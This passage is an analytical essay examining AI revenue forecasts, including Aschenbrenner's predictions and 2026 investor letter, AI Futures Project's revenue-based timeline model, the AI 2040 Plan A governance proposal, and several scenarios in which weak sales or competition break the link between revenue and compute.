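The 2030 cluster would need more than a fifth of current US electricity production. Aschenbrenner argued that each tenfold increase in spending had so far earned enough to justify the next. The $100 billion milestone matters because it falls in 2026, when companies would have to decide whether to build clusters costing hundreds of billions. He expected share prices to soar once AI became the main source of growth for America's largest companies. Each would then invest many hundreds of billions of dollars, funded partly by unprecedented bond sales.

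### Spending ahead of sales

In Aschenbrenner's account, a company with $100 billion of AI revenue might invest $300 billion because its managers and lenders expect far higher sales in 2028 or 2030. Most of the money comes from the company's older businesses and from borrowing, so spending on compute can exceed AI revenue, even at a company with few AI sales.

Compute can therefore grow much faster than revenue, both at the leading laboratory and at its competitors. If strong sales at OpenAI convince investors that AI is valuable, Google and Meta can use the same evidence to raise money.

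The spending forecasts of 2026 fit this account. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects $11 trillion of AI capital spending between 2024 and 2029 (许, *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*). Even if the large technology companies reinvest all of their operating cash flow, about $6 trillion, the industry would have to borrow more than $5 trillion.

The economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) think AI is a bubble. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* compares several estimates and finds that, to justify this investment, companies will need $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year in additional AI revenue by 2030. That is five to six times what they earn from AI now, even on very broad assumptions. Reaching it would take growth of about 50 percent a year. The laboratories have recently grown much faster than that, but the whole industry would have to sustain this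 rate for four years.

Investors' expectations can also change without a change in sales. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, that had borrowed heavily to buy AI-related shares. According to 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), its main holdings fell by more than 30 percent in July 2026, and the fund had to sell about $16 billion of shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. Roughly a day later, the same shares rose by 15 to 29 percent. Meanwhile, Anthropic's sales kept growing quickly. A slump that lasted a year instead of a month could stop the next round of datacentre construction even if customers kept buying.

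The $100 billion revenue milestone turned out not to be necessary. Aschenbrenner had predicted that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget by 2027. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the journalist Stephen Witt, who writes that this has already happened. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a $100 billion run rate when spending reached that level. Investors may have been looking at how fast sales were growing instead of waiting for a particular total. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that investors fund compute based on expectations, but it makes his revenue milestone much less useful for predicting when the spending will come.

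### Was the revenue forecast wrong?

Two scorecards of the essay posted on an online forum in 2026 found revenue behind schedule. The March scorecard, for which Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis, called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss because the highest figure it could find was $60 billion. One reader thought this was harsh, since the forecast was off by less than a factor of two and still had a few months left.

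The other scorecard, from mid-year, gave revenue no formal grade but excluded it from the successes. It repeated the $60 billion figure and added spring run rates of just over $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion to $20 billion for Anthropic. Those two total about $45 billion, so the $60 billion probably includes other companies' sales.

Such totals depend heavily on what counts as AI revenue. The Information's *AI Agenda* points out that Microsoft's total includes revenue from renting Azure servers to OpenAI and other firms. If a customer pays OpenAI $10 and OpenAI pays Microsoft $5 for servers, adding the two companies' revenue gives $15, although the customer spent only $10. Aschenbrenner's milestone was for products and API sales, so rent from AI laboratories arguably shouldn't count towards it. At the other extreme, Bernstein and Cummings's comparison implies that the industry already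 earns roughly $500 billion a year from AI.

Figures from the second half of 2026 are much closer to the forecast. Anthropic had a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July, about a third short of the $100 billion milestone. Aschenbrenner puts it at $81 billion in October, according to 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). If Anthropic keeps growing at the same pace, it will pass $100 billion in January 2027, about half a year late. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion during the summer of 2026, but the forecast was for one company.

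The original trend was more accurate than the date Aschenbrenner drew from it. Doubling every six months from OpenAI's $2 billion gives $81 billion at the end of October 2026, which is exactly Anthropic's figure. The match is partly luck, because the trend starts with OpenAI's revenue and ends with Anthropic's. OpenAI's run rate was only about $50 billion.

Anthropic's accounting also makes its run rate higher than it would be under OpenAI's method. Sacra explains that Anthropic records everything customers pay through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google as revenue, then lists the partners' share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Under OpenAI's method, Anthropic's run rate would reach $100 billion later.

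Aschenbrenner therefore seems to have been wrong mainly about the date. He was also wrong about the seller, which matters more for takeoff scenarios. He expected an established technology company to earn the money, perhaps from an office add-on, but the fastest growth came from an AI laboratory that charges mostly for usage. The Information reported in spring 2026 that sales of Microsoft's Office 365 Copilot had risen by 33 percent. Doubling every six months would require growth of 41 percent in a quarter, or 300 percent in a year.

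### The 2026 letter

On November 24, 2026, Aschenbrenner sent his fund's investors a letter of more than 160 pages. The Wall Street Journal reported on it the next day, and a stock analyst later posted the full text online, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence in 2028 and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to end 2027 with a combined run rate of more than $1 trillion.

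In 2024 he had treated revenue as what would persuade companies to invest. In the letter, revenue follows from AI speeding up its own development, much as in *AI 2027*. His evidence comes largely from the laboratories. 晓静 (2026) reports in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* that OpenAI's agents now do about eight days of work for every human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. About 15 percent of Anthropic's compute went to its own use of Claude in September 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and attributes about 80 percent of the speedup to AI help with research.

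Aschenbrenner predicts roughly three years' worth of progress in 2027, with a range of two to six. He expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95 percent by November. He admits that he assumed the curve behind those two dates rather than fitting it to data.

Alongside the revenue forecast, the letter includes a "naive model" in which the two companies' revenue reaches $6.3 trillion if progress runs at three times its normal speed. Laboratory revenue has been growing about fourfold a year, so three years of growth multiplies it by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and turns $98 billion into $6.3 trillion. Aschenbrenner lowers this to about $2 trillion because companies take time to adopt AI, and his $1 trillion forecast is lower still.

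凤凰网 also describes two ways customers might spend that much. AI could take over a small part of the world's white-collar work. Employers pay about $30 trillion a year for that work, and $1 trillion is 3.3 percent of it. Alternatively, 50,000 companies could each spend $20 million a year on Claude. Anthropic's heaviest Claude Code users spend less than $1,500 a month, so a company would need over 1,100 of them to reach $20 million. Across 50,000 companies, that is about 56 million people, more than the 50 million who now pay for ChatGPT. The total would be much easier to reach if companies paid for agents that work without a programmer, as Aschenbrenner expects.

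### How fast sales would have to grow

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $130 billion in October 2026 and would need to grow 7.7-fold to reach $1 trillion. Spread over 15 months, that is 14.6 percent a month:

- $130 billion × 1.146¹⁵ ≈ $1 trillion

From the end of October to the end of 2027 there are only 14 months, however, which raises the required rate to 15.7 percent. Anthropic's own recent growth was about half that. If the $81 billion is for the end of October, its run rate had grown by 7.6 percent a month since July:

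- $65 billion × 1.076³ ≈ $81 billion

The next table starts from $130 billion at the end of October 2026 and applies four growth rates. The threefold rate is the one You and Bye use for frontier AI revenue.

| Pace | Monthly growth | Growth in 12 months | Combined run rate, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July to October 2026 | 7.6% | 2.4-fold | $362B |
| Threefold a year | 9.6% | 3-fold | $468B |
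| Fourfold a year, as in the letter | 12.2% | 4-fold | $655B |
| Needed for $1 trillion | 15.7% | 5.8-fold | $1,000B |

The letter's trend falls about a third short of the forecast, so growth would have to speed up. This requirement will seem modest to someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's view of AI progress, because sales would have to grow only about a quarter faster than the fourfold trend, while he expects progress to become three times as fast. Without that acceleration in AI progress, $1 trillion looks very unlikely, because Anthropic's growth would have to double just as the company becomes several times larger.

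Growth of 15.7 percent a month has a precedent. Anthropic grew by an average of about 22 percent a month from the start of 2025 to October 2026, going from $1 billion to $81 billion. But the dollar amounts were far smaller. In December 2027 alone, the combined run rate would have to rise by $136 billion, more than the two companies' total in October 2026. If OpenAI only doubled, to $100 billion, Anthropic would need to grow by almost 19 percent a month to make up the difference.

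Professional investors expect much less, generally putting Anthropic's run rate at $120 billion to $200 billion by the end of 2027, according to 凤凰网. If the run rate grew 7.6 percent a month, it would reach $226 billion by then, so even the top of their range implies that growth slows.

Compute is another obstacle. Patel estimates that each laboratory will have just over 5 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2026, and that Anthropic earns about $50 million a year per megawatt, apparently counting only the compute that serves customers. At that rate, $1 trillion in annual sales would require 20 gigawatts, nearly twice the two companies' combined capacity, and the research that is supposed to drive the growth would require more. If revenue per megawatt doubled, as Patel thinks it might, 10 gigawatts would be enough for those sales.

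### Aschenbrenner's financial stake

Aschenbrenner stands to gain if investors accept his forecast. Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding, and the stake has risen about 14.8-fold since the fund invested in early 2025. The fund also holds the memory-chip makers SK Hynix, Kioxia and SanDisk, which would sell more if the laboratories kept expanding. Varun notes that Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

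The timing gives Aschenbrenner a further reason to be optimistic in public. The letter reports that the fund lost 65 percent after fees in the third quarter, though it was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September. Dina reports that the fund isn't accepting new investors for now, so the letter isn't a direct appeal for new money. But existing investors have to decide whether to stay, and a forecast of $1 trillion in sales gives them a reason to. Aschenbrenner probably believes the forecast, since he has bet on rapid AI progress since 2024, but those bets also make him a poor judge of how likely it is.

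## AI 2040 and the use of revenue to date automated coding

In August 2026, AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, added revenue to its forecasting model as a gauge of AI capability. The model uses revenue to help estimate when the leading company will have an Automated Coder, an AI worth more to the company than its human programmers. Its figures for computing power are estimated separately, so a higher revenue figure can change the estimated date of the Automated Coder without increasing the computing power in the model.

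### Why the forecasters wanted another gauge

The original model relied on time horizons, which measure the coding tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. AI Futures Project now sees two large weaknesses in this method. It isn't clear which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about how fast time horizons will grow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how much the second problem matters. Changing one of the model's 33 parameters, which controls whether growth in time horizons speeds up, could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

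The group therefore added two more methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue. Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles their speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 21 months and gives a date in spring 2028. AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight, partly because the revenue of a company with an Automated Coder is harder to estimate.

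All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the dates are not independent, because each method only sets how capable AI has to be, and the same forecast of capability growth turns that level into a date. The same people also chose the parameters for every method and acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards the dates they already expected.

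### Tenfold revenue for every 15 points

The revenue method measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale built from many benchmarks. According to AI Futures Project, the leading company's run rate has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points:

- Run rate = starting run rate × 10^(rise in ECI ÷ 15)

AI Futures Project put the index at 161 in August 2026. Anthropic had the highest sales, with a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July. If the index rose by 5 points, the formula would give:

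- $65 billion × 10^(5/15) ≈ $65 billion × 2.15 ≈ $140 billion

The group also projects that the index will rise 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth and a run rate of $650 billion by the summer of 2027. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect it to slow down soon, so they use five- to sevenfold annual growth in the model instead. If capability keeps improving at the same pace, a tenfold rise in revenue would correspond to a rise of 18 to 21 points on the index instead of 15. The model's growth rate therefore comes from the forecasters' judgment rather than the fit. It is still much faster than the roughly threefold growth Dean projected for OpenBrain.

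To get a date, the forecasters also have to guess how much the leading company will earn when it first has an Automated Coder. A comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* suggested that one possible sign is AI for coding being about to earn more than all software engineers combined. The table below uses three invented thresholds to show how much the guess affects the date. It starts from the same $65 billion, and its last column uses Anthropic's growth rate between July and October.

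| Run rate at which the Automated Coder arrives | Tenfold a year | Sevenfold | Fivefold | 2.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300B | March 2027 | May 2027 | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| $1T | October 2027 | December 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| $3T | March 2028 | July 2028 | December 2028 | December 2030 |

If revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, a threshold ten times higher delays the date by 14 to 17 months. The main attraction of using a measure that grows this fast is that a large disagreement about the threshold changes the date only modestly. The method is much more fragile if growth slows to the rate in the last column, where the same disagreement shifts the date by more than two and a half years.

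### What the formula leaves out

AI Futures Project notes that the formula leaves out two causes of revenue growth, which are changes in the share of compute that serves customers and in the margin on serving them. It adds that revenue might not grow exponentially with the index even if both stayed the same.

These omissions are large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If revenue grows tenfold, each dollar of compute has to bring in two and a half times as much as it did a year earlier. Moving chips from research to customers can provide some of this increase, but a company that already uses half of its chips to serve customers can double its sales this way only once. More efficient models and chips also help. Across the industry, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

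Epoch AI points out that revenue growth may also slow once the top companies have so much of the world's compute that they can expand only about as fast as total chip production grows. This is a good reason for the forecasters to enter less than tenfold growth, though it doesn't explain why the slowdown should start now.

The formula also includes only a model's absolute score, but a company's revenue depends on how far its model is ahead of cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A model that scores 161 today will therefore be worth far less in a year, when several companies can offer the same performance cheaply.

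Readers of the AI Futures Project's update raised similar objections. One pointed out that if enough companies were close to the frontier, competition could hold revenue down while capability kept rising. Another trusted revenue the least of the three methods, because wider adoption and financing from suppliers could raise sales even if capability didn't improve. Changing the threshold can't correct for both problems, because the first would make the Automated Coder look further away than it is and the second would make it look closer.

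The fit also seems to describe Anthropic better than it describes the leading company. Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, according to Palazzolo and Efrati, while OpenAI led with $6 billion. By October 2026 Anthropic led with $81 billion, so the highest run rate at any company had grown about fourfold a year. If the index rose by 15 points a year throughout, a tenfold rise in the leader's revenue took about 24 points. Following Anthropic, which started behind and later took the lead, makes sales look more sensitive to capability than they were for the leading company.

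### Sales since August

Revenue has not followed the latest jump in capability, although it has had little time to. The index record reached 174 in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. That is 13 points above the August figure, for which the formula gives:

- $65 billion × 10^(13/15) ≈ $65 billion × 7.4 ≈ $480 billion

With the flatter relationship of 24 points for a tenfold rise, the result would be about $225 billion. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in October, before the new model went on sale. It would have to grow by about 34 percent a month to reach $480 billion within six months of the release, or by 16 percent a month to get there within a year. Anthropic's monthly growth has averaged 22 percent over the long run and was recently 7.6 percent, so reaching $480 billion in six months looks very unlikely, while reaching it in a year looks difficult.

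A lag explains why October's sales don't reflect a November model, but not why growth was so slow from July to October. If customers always took six months to respond to better models, sales in those months would reflect progress made early in the year. At the usual pace of 15 points a year, three months of progress should raise revenue by 78 percent. Even the forecasters' lower rates give 50 to 63 percent, but Anthropic's run rate rose by 25 percent.

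The formula fits much better over a longer period. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in the summer that Anthropic's revenue had grown sevenfold since the start of the year. Including the growth from July to October, revenue rose almost ninefold in ten months, while the formula gives about sevenfold if the index rose at its usual pace. Revenue grew much faster than the formula predicts until July, and more slowly after that.

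That unevenness makes revenue less useful for measuring capability. A forecaster who knew only Anthropic's revenue would have concluded that capability rose by almost 13 points in the first seven months of 2026 and by less than 1.5 points in the next three. The index record jumped just after that. Revenue may still be a reasonable guide over a year or two, but a single good or bad quarter should barely change a forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive.

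### Selling AI under Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends that governments make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, in order to delay superintelligence until 2040. Selling more agents would then no longer give a company much of a lead. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that Kokotajlo and colleagues see only a 5 to 20 percent chance of it or something like it happening. The plan is therefore a poor forecast of what AI companies will earn, but it's useful for seeing which steps of the feedback loop depend on secrecy and unrestricted research.

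Companies keep selling AI throughout the scenario. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, they can keep running existing models for customers while governments restrict new training runs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba then train better models in monitored datacentres in the early 2030s, under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise at the same rate. Development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts.

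The restrictions fall mainly on research. Customers can use AI widely except in the riskiest areas, which Windfall Trust says include AI research. This limits the shorter loop in *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its own research.

### Who gets the money

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply by the plan's authors to a critic at Google DeepMind, says that the slowdown and public research would "dramatically cut AI company profits" in the short run, compared with an unrestricted race. It predicts higher profits under Plan A in the longer run, because a race would probably kill everyone. It also predicts that AI companies would be the biggest winners in an economy transformed by AI, and that Nvidia would continue to make large profits. One commenter thought the reply dodged Krier's criticism, since AI companies would still take over much of the economy. Both can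 be right, because profits could be far lower than in a race and still be enormous.

Governments take part of the gains by capping compute and the number of robots and auctioning permits for both. The proceeds fund a yearly payment to citizens, which Astral Codex Ten puts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for the scenario's very large fall in prices.

Paying $25,000 to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion, or 65 times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. If permits cover the whole cost, the companies that buy them have to earn at least that much from AI and robots or raise the difference from investors. The 2035 payment is 64 times larger. Krier doubts that permits could raise enough money, and also doubts the 50 percent economic growth that the plan's economic model projects for 2032. These doubts are closely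 connected because the permits are worth that much only if AI and robots have already taken over a large part of the economy.

### Why sales no longer buy a lead

Public research changes what a company gains from its own discoveries. Suppose a company finds a way to cut the cost of serving customers by 20 percent. In *AI 2027*, it could keep the method secret and either earn a higher margin or spend the savings on more research. Under Plan A, its competitors learn the method too, and competition would probably force the companies to pass most of the savings on to customers.

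In a more dramatic example from the scenario, a Chinese company gets early results in 2031 on AI that can learn on the job from small amounts of data. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that companies and nonprofits worldwide quickly notice. The method would be extremely valuable commercially, but it would undermine safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe. Those arguments depend on studying a model before customers use it, and a model that learns on the job could gain new abilities afterwards. Even if regulators allowed the method, its discoverer would have only a short time to profit from it before others caught up.

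Krier objects that forced disclosure would weaken the incentive to make such discoveries. *AI 2040* agrees and calls this "a feature, not a bug", because nobody can undo a discovery and new algorithms may leak to secret projects. A company would then have much less reason than OpenBrain to keep chips for research, because it would still give up the revenue those chips could earn from customers, while most of the benefit would go to everyone. Companies would probably use more of their compute for customers and less for research, the opposite of what happens in *AI 2027*.

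A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan argued that publishing research would speed up progress. Most advances in AI, including the design behind today's language models, spread because companies and researchers gave them away. If publishing speeds up research more than the loss of commercial incentive slows it down, algorithms could improve faster than AI Futures Project wants. One company would still find it hard to pull ahead, since its rivals would have the same algorithms.

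### Compute still gives an advantage

The plan tries to slow progress in algorithms and get most improvements from larger training runs, which are expensive, so money still matters. A company with high sales can outbid others for permits and chips, which means the third step of the loop, from revenue to compute, still partly works. As long as the ceiling holds, the company can use the extra compute to serve more customers, but not to build a more capable model than the rules allow.

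The advantage would return if the agreement collapsed. According to Windfall Trust, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought worries that holding back algorithms while compute grows would create "dry tinder", making any later intelligence explosion much faster. The companies with the most compute, probably those that had sold the most AI, would then be best placed to pull ahead. AI 2040 proposes letting governments disable or destroy large datacentres if the agreement breaks down. Higher sales could still give a company the lead if governments acted too slowly.

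## Scenarios with weak sales or no dominant seller

Under Plan A, governments deliberately prevent developers from using sales revenue to gain a lead. In several other scenarios, the feedback loop between revenue and reinvestment breaks unintentionally, because investors lose interest, customers switch to cheap models, chips run short, or AI destroys the incomes that ultimately pay for it.

### Investors lose interest

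In "Plateau", one of CFG's five scenarios, AI spreads slowly because fitting it into a complicated business takes years of customisation, security reviews and staff training. Agents do narrow jobs well but lose track of long ones. In late 2025, AI companies begin to run out of good training data and find it harder to raise money for huge datacentres, while a trade war makes those datacentres more expensive.

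The shortage of money takes about a year to affect model training. Training runs are still growing in mid-2026 because companies had funded the datacentres and started building them before the downturn. Late in the year, a lack of money and data finally stops companies from training larger models, and most of them turn to selling what they already have. In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, makes one last attempt at a larger model, using five times more compute than any public model.

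The scenario then has two possible endings. In one, the new model is only slightly better, AI share prices collapse, and only the biggest companies survive comfortably. In the other, the model works, and the leading chipmaker's shares jump 20 percent. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers, and four months later a company known for giving its models away has matched FrontierAI's model.

Demand for running AI models keeps climbing throughout "Plateau", even during the downturn. So the scenario mainly reverses the assumption that investors will keep adding money to what customers pay, rather than the assumption that customers will buy. It is a poor test of whether a funding shortage alone could stop a takeoff, because AI also stops improving. The two endings suggest that the technology matters more than funding, since FrontierAI spends the same amount in both.

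The one-year delay also weakens the argument that a funding crisis would prevent the events of *AI 2027*. The takeoff in that scenario lasts about a year, so OpenBrain might finish it on chips that were already running when the funding stopped, if it could still pay the rent on them.

At least the dates in "Plateau" are wrong. CFG's drought begins in 2025, but *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK Government Office for Science's set of five scenarios for testing government policy, reports that outside funding for AI companies rose by over 200 percent that year. In one of the five, "Slow Burn", a crash comes in 2028. Many start-ups collapse, but large technology companies prove resilient, and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. The Government Office for Science also argues that a real downturn would probably be milder than the 2008 crash, because companies often pay for AI investment out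 of their own past profits.

### Investors who no longer need to see sales

CFG's fast scenario, "Take-off", assumes the opposite. Early agents earn such large returns that investors keep paying for more compute, and training compute grows more than fivefold a year. CFG gives no sales figures for this scenario. If compute became cheaper at the rate in Dean's forecast, about 1.4-fold a year, spending on training would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year. That is faster than OpenBrain's revenue grows in 2026 or 2027, so investors would have to cover a growing share of the cost or developers would have to move chips to training from other uses.

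In "Take-off", investment then stops depending on sales. By 2027, demand exceeds what AI companies can supply, and developers complain about strict usage limits. FrontierAI responds by keeping its newest model to itself and skipping the safety work that a public release would require. It already has the money to expand its datacentres through 2028, and its executives believe private demonstrations will be enough to raise more.

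OpenBrain also withholds its best models in early 2027, but its revenue still triples that year. FrontierAI's executives are betting that investors will pay for capability they have seen in a meeting, even if no one is buying it. That seems plausible for a year or two, given how much AI investment has exceeded AI revenue. If they are right, a company could go through most of a takeoff with unimpressive sales, and outsiders watching its revenue would miss the takeoff.

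However, FrontierAI has a close Chinese competitor, UnboundAI, which gets five times more compute through an alliance that the Chinese president arranges with a large technology company. FrontierAI releases a superhuman system in November 2028, and UnboundAI releases its own two months later. UnboundAI gives away two of the system's three versions, which suggests that it doesn't depend on sales to stay competitive.

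### Who earns the money

The Government Office for Science varies the number of sellers separately from how capable AI becomes. It scores each scenario on "distribution and model access" from 1, where a few companies and countries monopolise the best AI and the public has limited access, to 5, where many compete and everyone can afford it. It also scores capability from 1 to 5, but even a 1 means AI well beyond that of 2026.

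| Scenario | Capability | Access | Leading sellers in 2030 | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | US companies, with a narrow lead | Customers, through lower prices |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | Many US, Chinese and European companies | Businesses that adapt cheap open models |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | Several US companies | Fast adopters and workers whose pay rises |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Two US companies | Those two companies, asset owners and a few skilled professionals |
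| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | A partnership between the US government and leading companies | Owners of assets, especially compute and energy |

"Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" are the most useful pair to compare, because AI is equally capable in both. In "Transformation Economy", only two companies can afford the training runs for the best models. Rivals lose customers to these two, then collapse or retreat into niches. Freely downloadable models fall about 18 months behind, compared with about three months in the evidence that the British authors cite. Profits flow out of the UK, and UK unemployment reaches recession levels.

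In this scenario, the feedback loop works much as it does in *AI 2027*, and customers, capital and compute all end up in the same place. But this market dominance doesn't lead to a takeoff or superintelligence. AI does much of the research on new AI, with diminishing returns because compute and good data run short.

CFG's "Big AI" describes another way that strong sales might not lead to takeoff. Five American companies take most of the market, and analysts expect them to double their revenue within a few years. In one ending, the five are rumoured to have quietly divided the world market among themselves. Capability is no longer their priority, and they concentrate on keeping users engaged and making money from them. The reinvestment assumption fails because the companies have more profitable uses for their ample revenue than racing. This possibility does not arise in *AI 2027* because OpenBrain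 always has a rival a few months behind it. A company that no longer feared its rivals would have less reason to spend everything on research.

The British "Take-Off" reaches superhuman AI in 2029 with hardly any competition between sellers in the United States. The government and the leading companies jointly control the best systems. The public gets models that are about six months behind the frontier but still far cheaper than human workers. Control over access matters more than market share in this scenario, because the partnership can use its best AI to extend its lead without selling it.

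### Good enough and nearly free

"Open Frontier" reverses the assumption that the best model earns the most money. Businesses find they don't need the best model for most work. Compute is scarce, so they choose open models that cost less and need fewer chips. In 2028 the leading developers' valuations fall, which sets off a wider market correction. AI is still widely used and adds considerably to economic growth, but intense competition keeps prices low.

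In 2027 OpenBrain's customers pay about $8.30 for every dollar of compute that serves them. If an open model could do the same work with the same chips, any company with a datacentre could offer that model for much less. Suppose competition cut OpenBrain's price to $2 per dollar of compute. The same usage would then bring in about $34 billion instead of $140 billion, and the $34 billion would cover a third of OpenBrain's compute bill for the year. Customers would use more at the lower price, but each extra sale would take chips away from research.

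L Rudolf L's *A history of the future, 2025-2040* (2025) makes a similar argument in more commercial detail. In this scenario, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek give away models that trail the best ones throughout 2025 and 2026 but are good enough for most purposes. OpenAI suffers most because it relies on consumers and competes with companies that build products on its models, which leads many of those companies to switch suppliers.

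In this scenario, OpenAI plans to be the first to offer an AI that can fully replace an office worker, and to use that lead to bring in revenue of more than 10 percent of world GDP. That would be over $10 trillion a year, more than 70 times OpenBrain's revenue in 2027. OpenAI starts selling a model called o7 for $500 a month in 2027 and aims for $1 trillion in annualized revenue in 2029. Reaching that target at $500 a month would take 167 million subscriptions, more than three times as many as ChatGPT has now, and each would bring in over 20 times as much.

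In one scenario, earlier AI reduces demand for capable agents. By the time these agents arrive, businesses have already automated much of their routine digital work with simpler software that calls a model in a fixed series of steps. AI has also made that software so cheap to write that many new sellers enter the market and prices collapse. A smarter model is hard to sell to a company whose current tools do the job. This problem does not arise in *AI 2027*, where each new agent has a large market as soon as it arrives.

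So far, the problem looks smaller than L Rudolf L expected. Anthropic doubled the price of its top model and kept selling more, which suggests that many customers, especially programmers, still pay for the best. The argument would be stronger if models became good enough that customers could no longer tell them apart.

The companies in this scenario end up in different businesses:

- Anthropic concentrates on AI that improves itself.
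- OpenAI tries to put its products everywhere.
- Google pursues scientific breakthroughs, living off its older businesses and its large supply of chips.
- xAI works on engineering and robots.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* has a milder version of this split. Its companies enter a "deployment race" in which more users bring more money, compute and data. But some pursue consumers and others businesses, so each can benefit from its own feedback loop without taking the others' customers.

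In L Rudolf L's story, Anthropic has AI systems in 2028 that are superhuman at coding and AI research, but the economics of self-improvement are disappointing because experiments need so much compute. One reader objected that superintelligence should follow within a year. Rudolf replied that AI progress doesn't slow down in the story. He said that AI does research at unprecedented speed after about 2028, but still needs expensive experiments, and that by then a lack of intelligence limits almost nothing in the wider world. They disagree about how fast a takeoff would go, and neither argument depends on how much any company sells.

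### A slower supply of chips

*Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's position as AI advances, takes much of its compute forecast from *AI 2027* but assumes slower growth. The AI Futures Project had expected the world's AI datacentres to reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. *Europe 2031* forecasts about 370 gigawatts in 2031, more than ten times the roughly 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026.

The main reason is a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The forecast allows for about 700 of them by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts from 2026 onwards, a little more than the forecast requires. Annual growth in compute falls from 3.4-fold in the past to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. Most of this slowdown comes after 2027, when OpenBrain's takeoff is already over, so it doesn't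 directly contradict *AI 2027*, but it matters for anyone who expects the same events a few years later.

Slower growth in the world's chip supply makes it harder for one company to expand without taking chips from others. If a company with 20 percent of the world's capacity wants to double its own within a year, its share can fall to 18 percent if the total grows 2.2-fold, but must rise to 32 percent if the total grows only 1.25-fold. High sales would then matter more to the company than they do in *AI 2027*, because it would have to outbid rivals for chips they expected to get. A fixed supply slows every company down, but it could also widen the gap between the richest company and the rest.

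*Europe 2031* divides compute by region, so it doesn't say which company would win that contest. In 2031, the United States has a little under 70 percent, China about 15 percent, Europe just over 5 percent and the rest of the world about 11 percent. A company with OpenBrain's 20 percent share would have about 75 gigawatts, more than three times as much as all of Europe.

China's share also depends on the unit. *Europe 2031* puts it at about 11 percent today in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The 15 percent it gives China for 2031 therefore isn't comparable with Dean's 12 percent for 2027.

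In the epilogue, Europe changes course and reaches 15 percent of the world's compute by 2031, with most of the gain coming out of the United States' share. The world's total stays the same, since chipmakers are already producing about as much as they can. But part of the plan is to attract investment from American AI companies, and a datacentre in France that an American company rents would add to Europe's share without giving a European company any compute. Europe would gain bargaining power over access to AI, but OpenBrain could keep its whole lead.

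### AI that destroys its customers' incomes

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a memo from June 2028 and focuses mainly on what could go wrong for investors. CitriniResearch is an investment research firm, a lesser-known one according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), which suggested that the memo had helped cause a fall in share prices that week.

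In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI, and those workers spend less. Companies that sell to them lose revenue, so they cut more staff and buy more AI to protect their profits. By June 2028, US unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its peak. Consumer spending holds up at first because well-paid workers who lose their jobs live on their savings for two or three quarters. It then falls sharply because the highest-paid 10 percent of Americans account for more than half of it, and AI replaces many of them.

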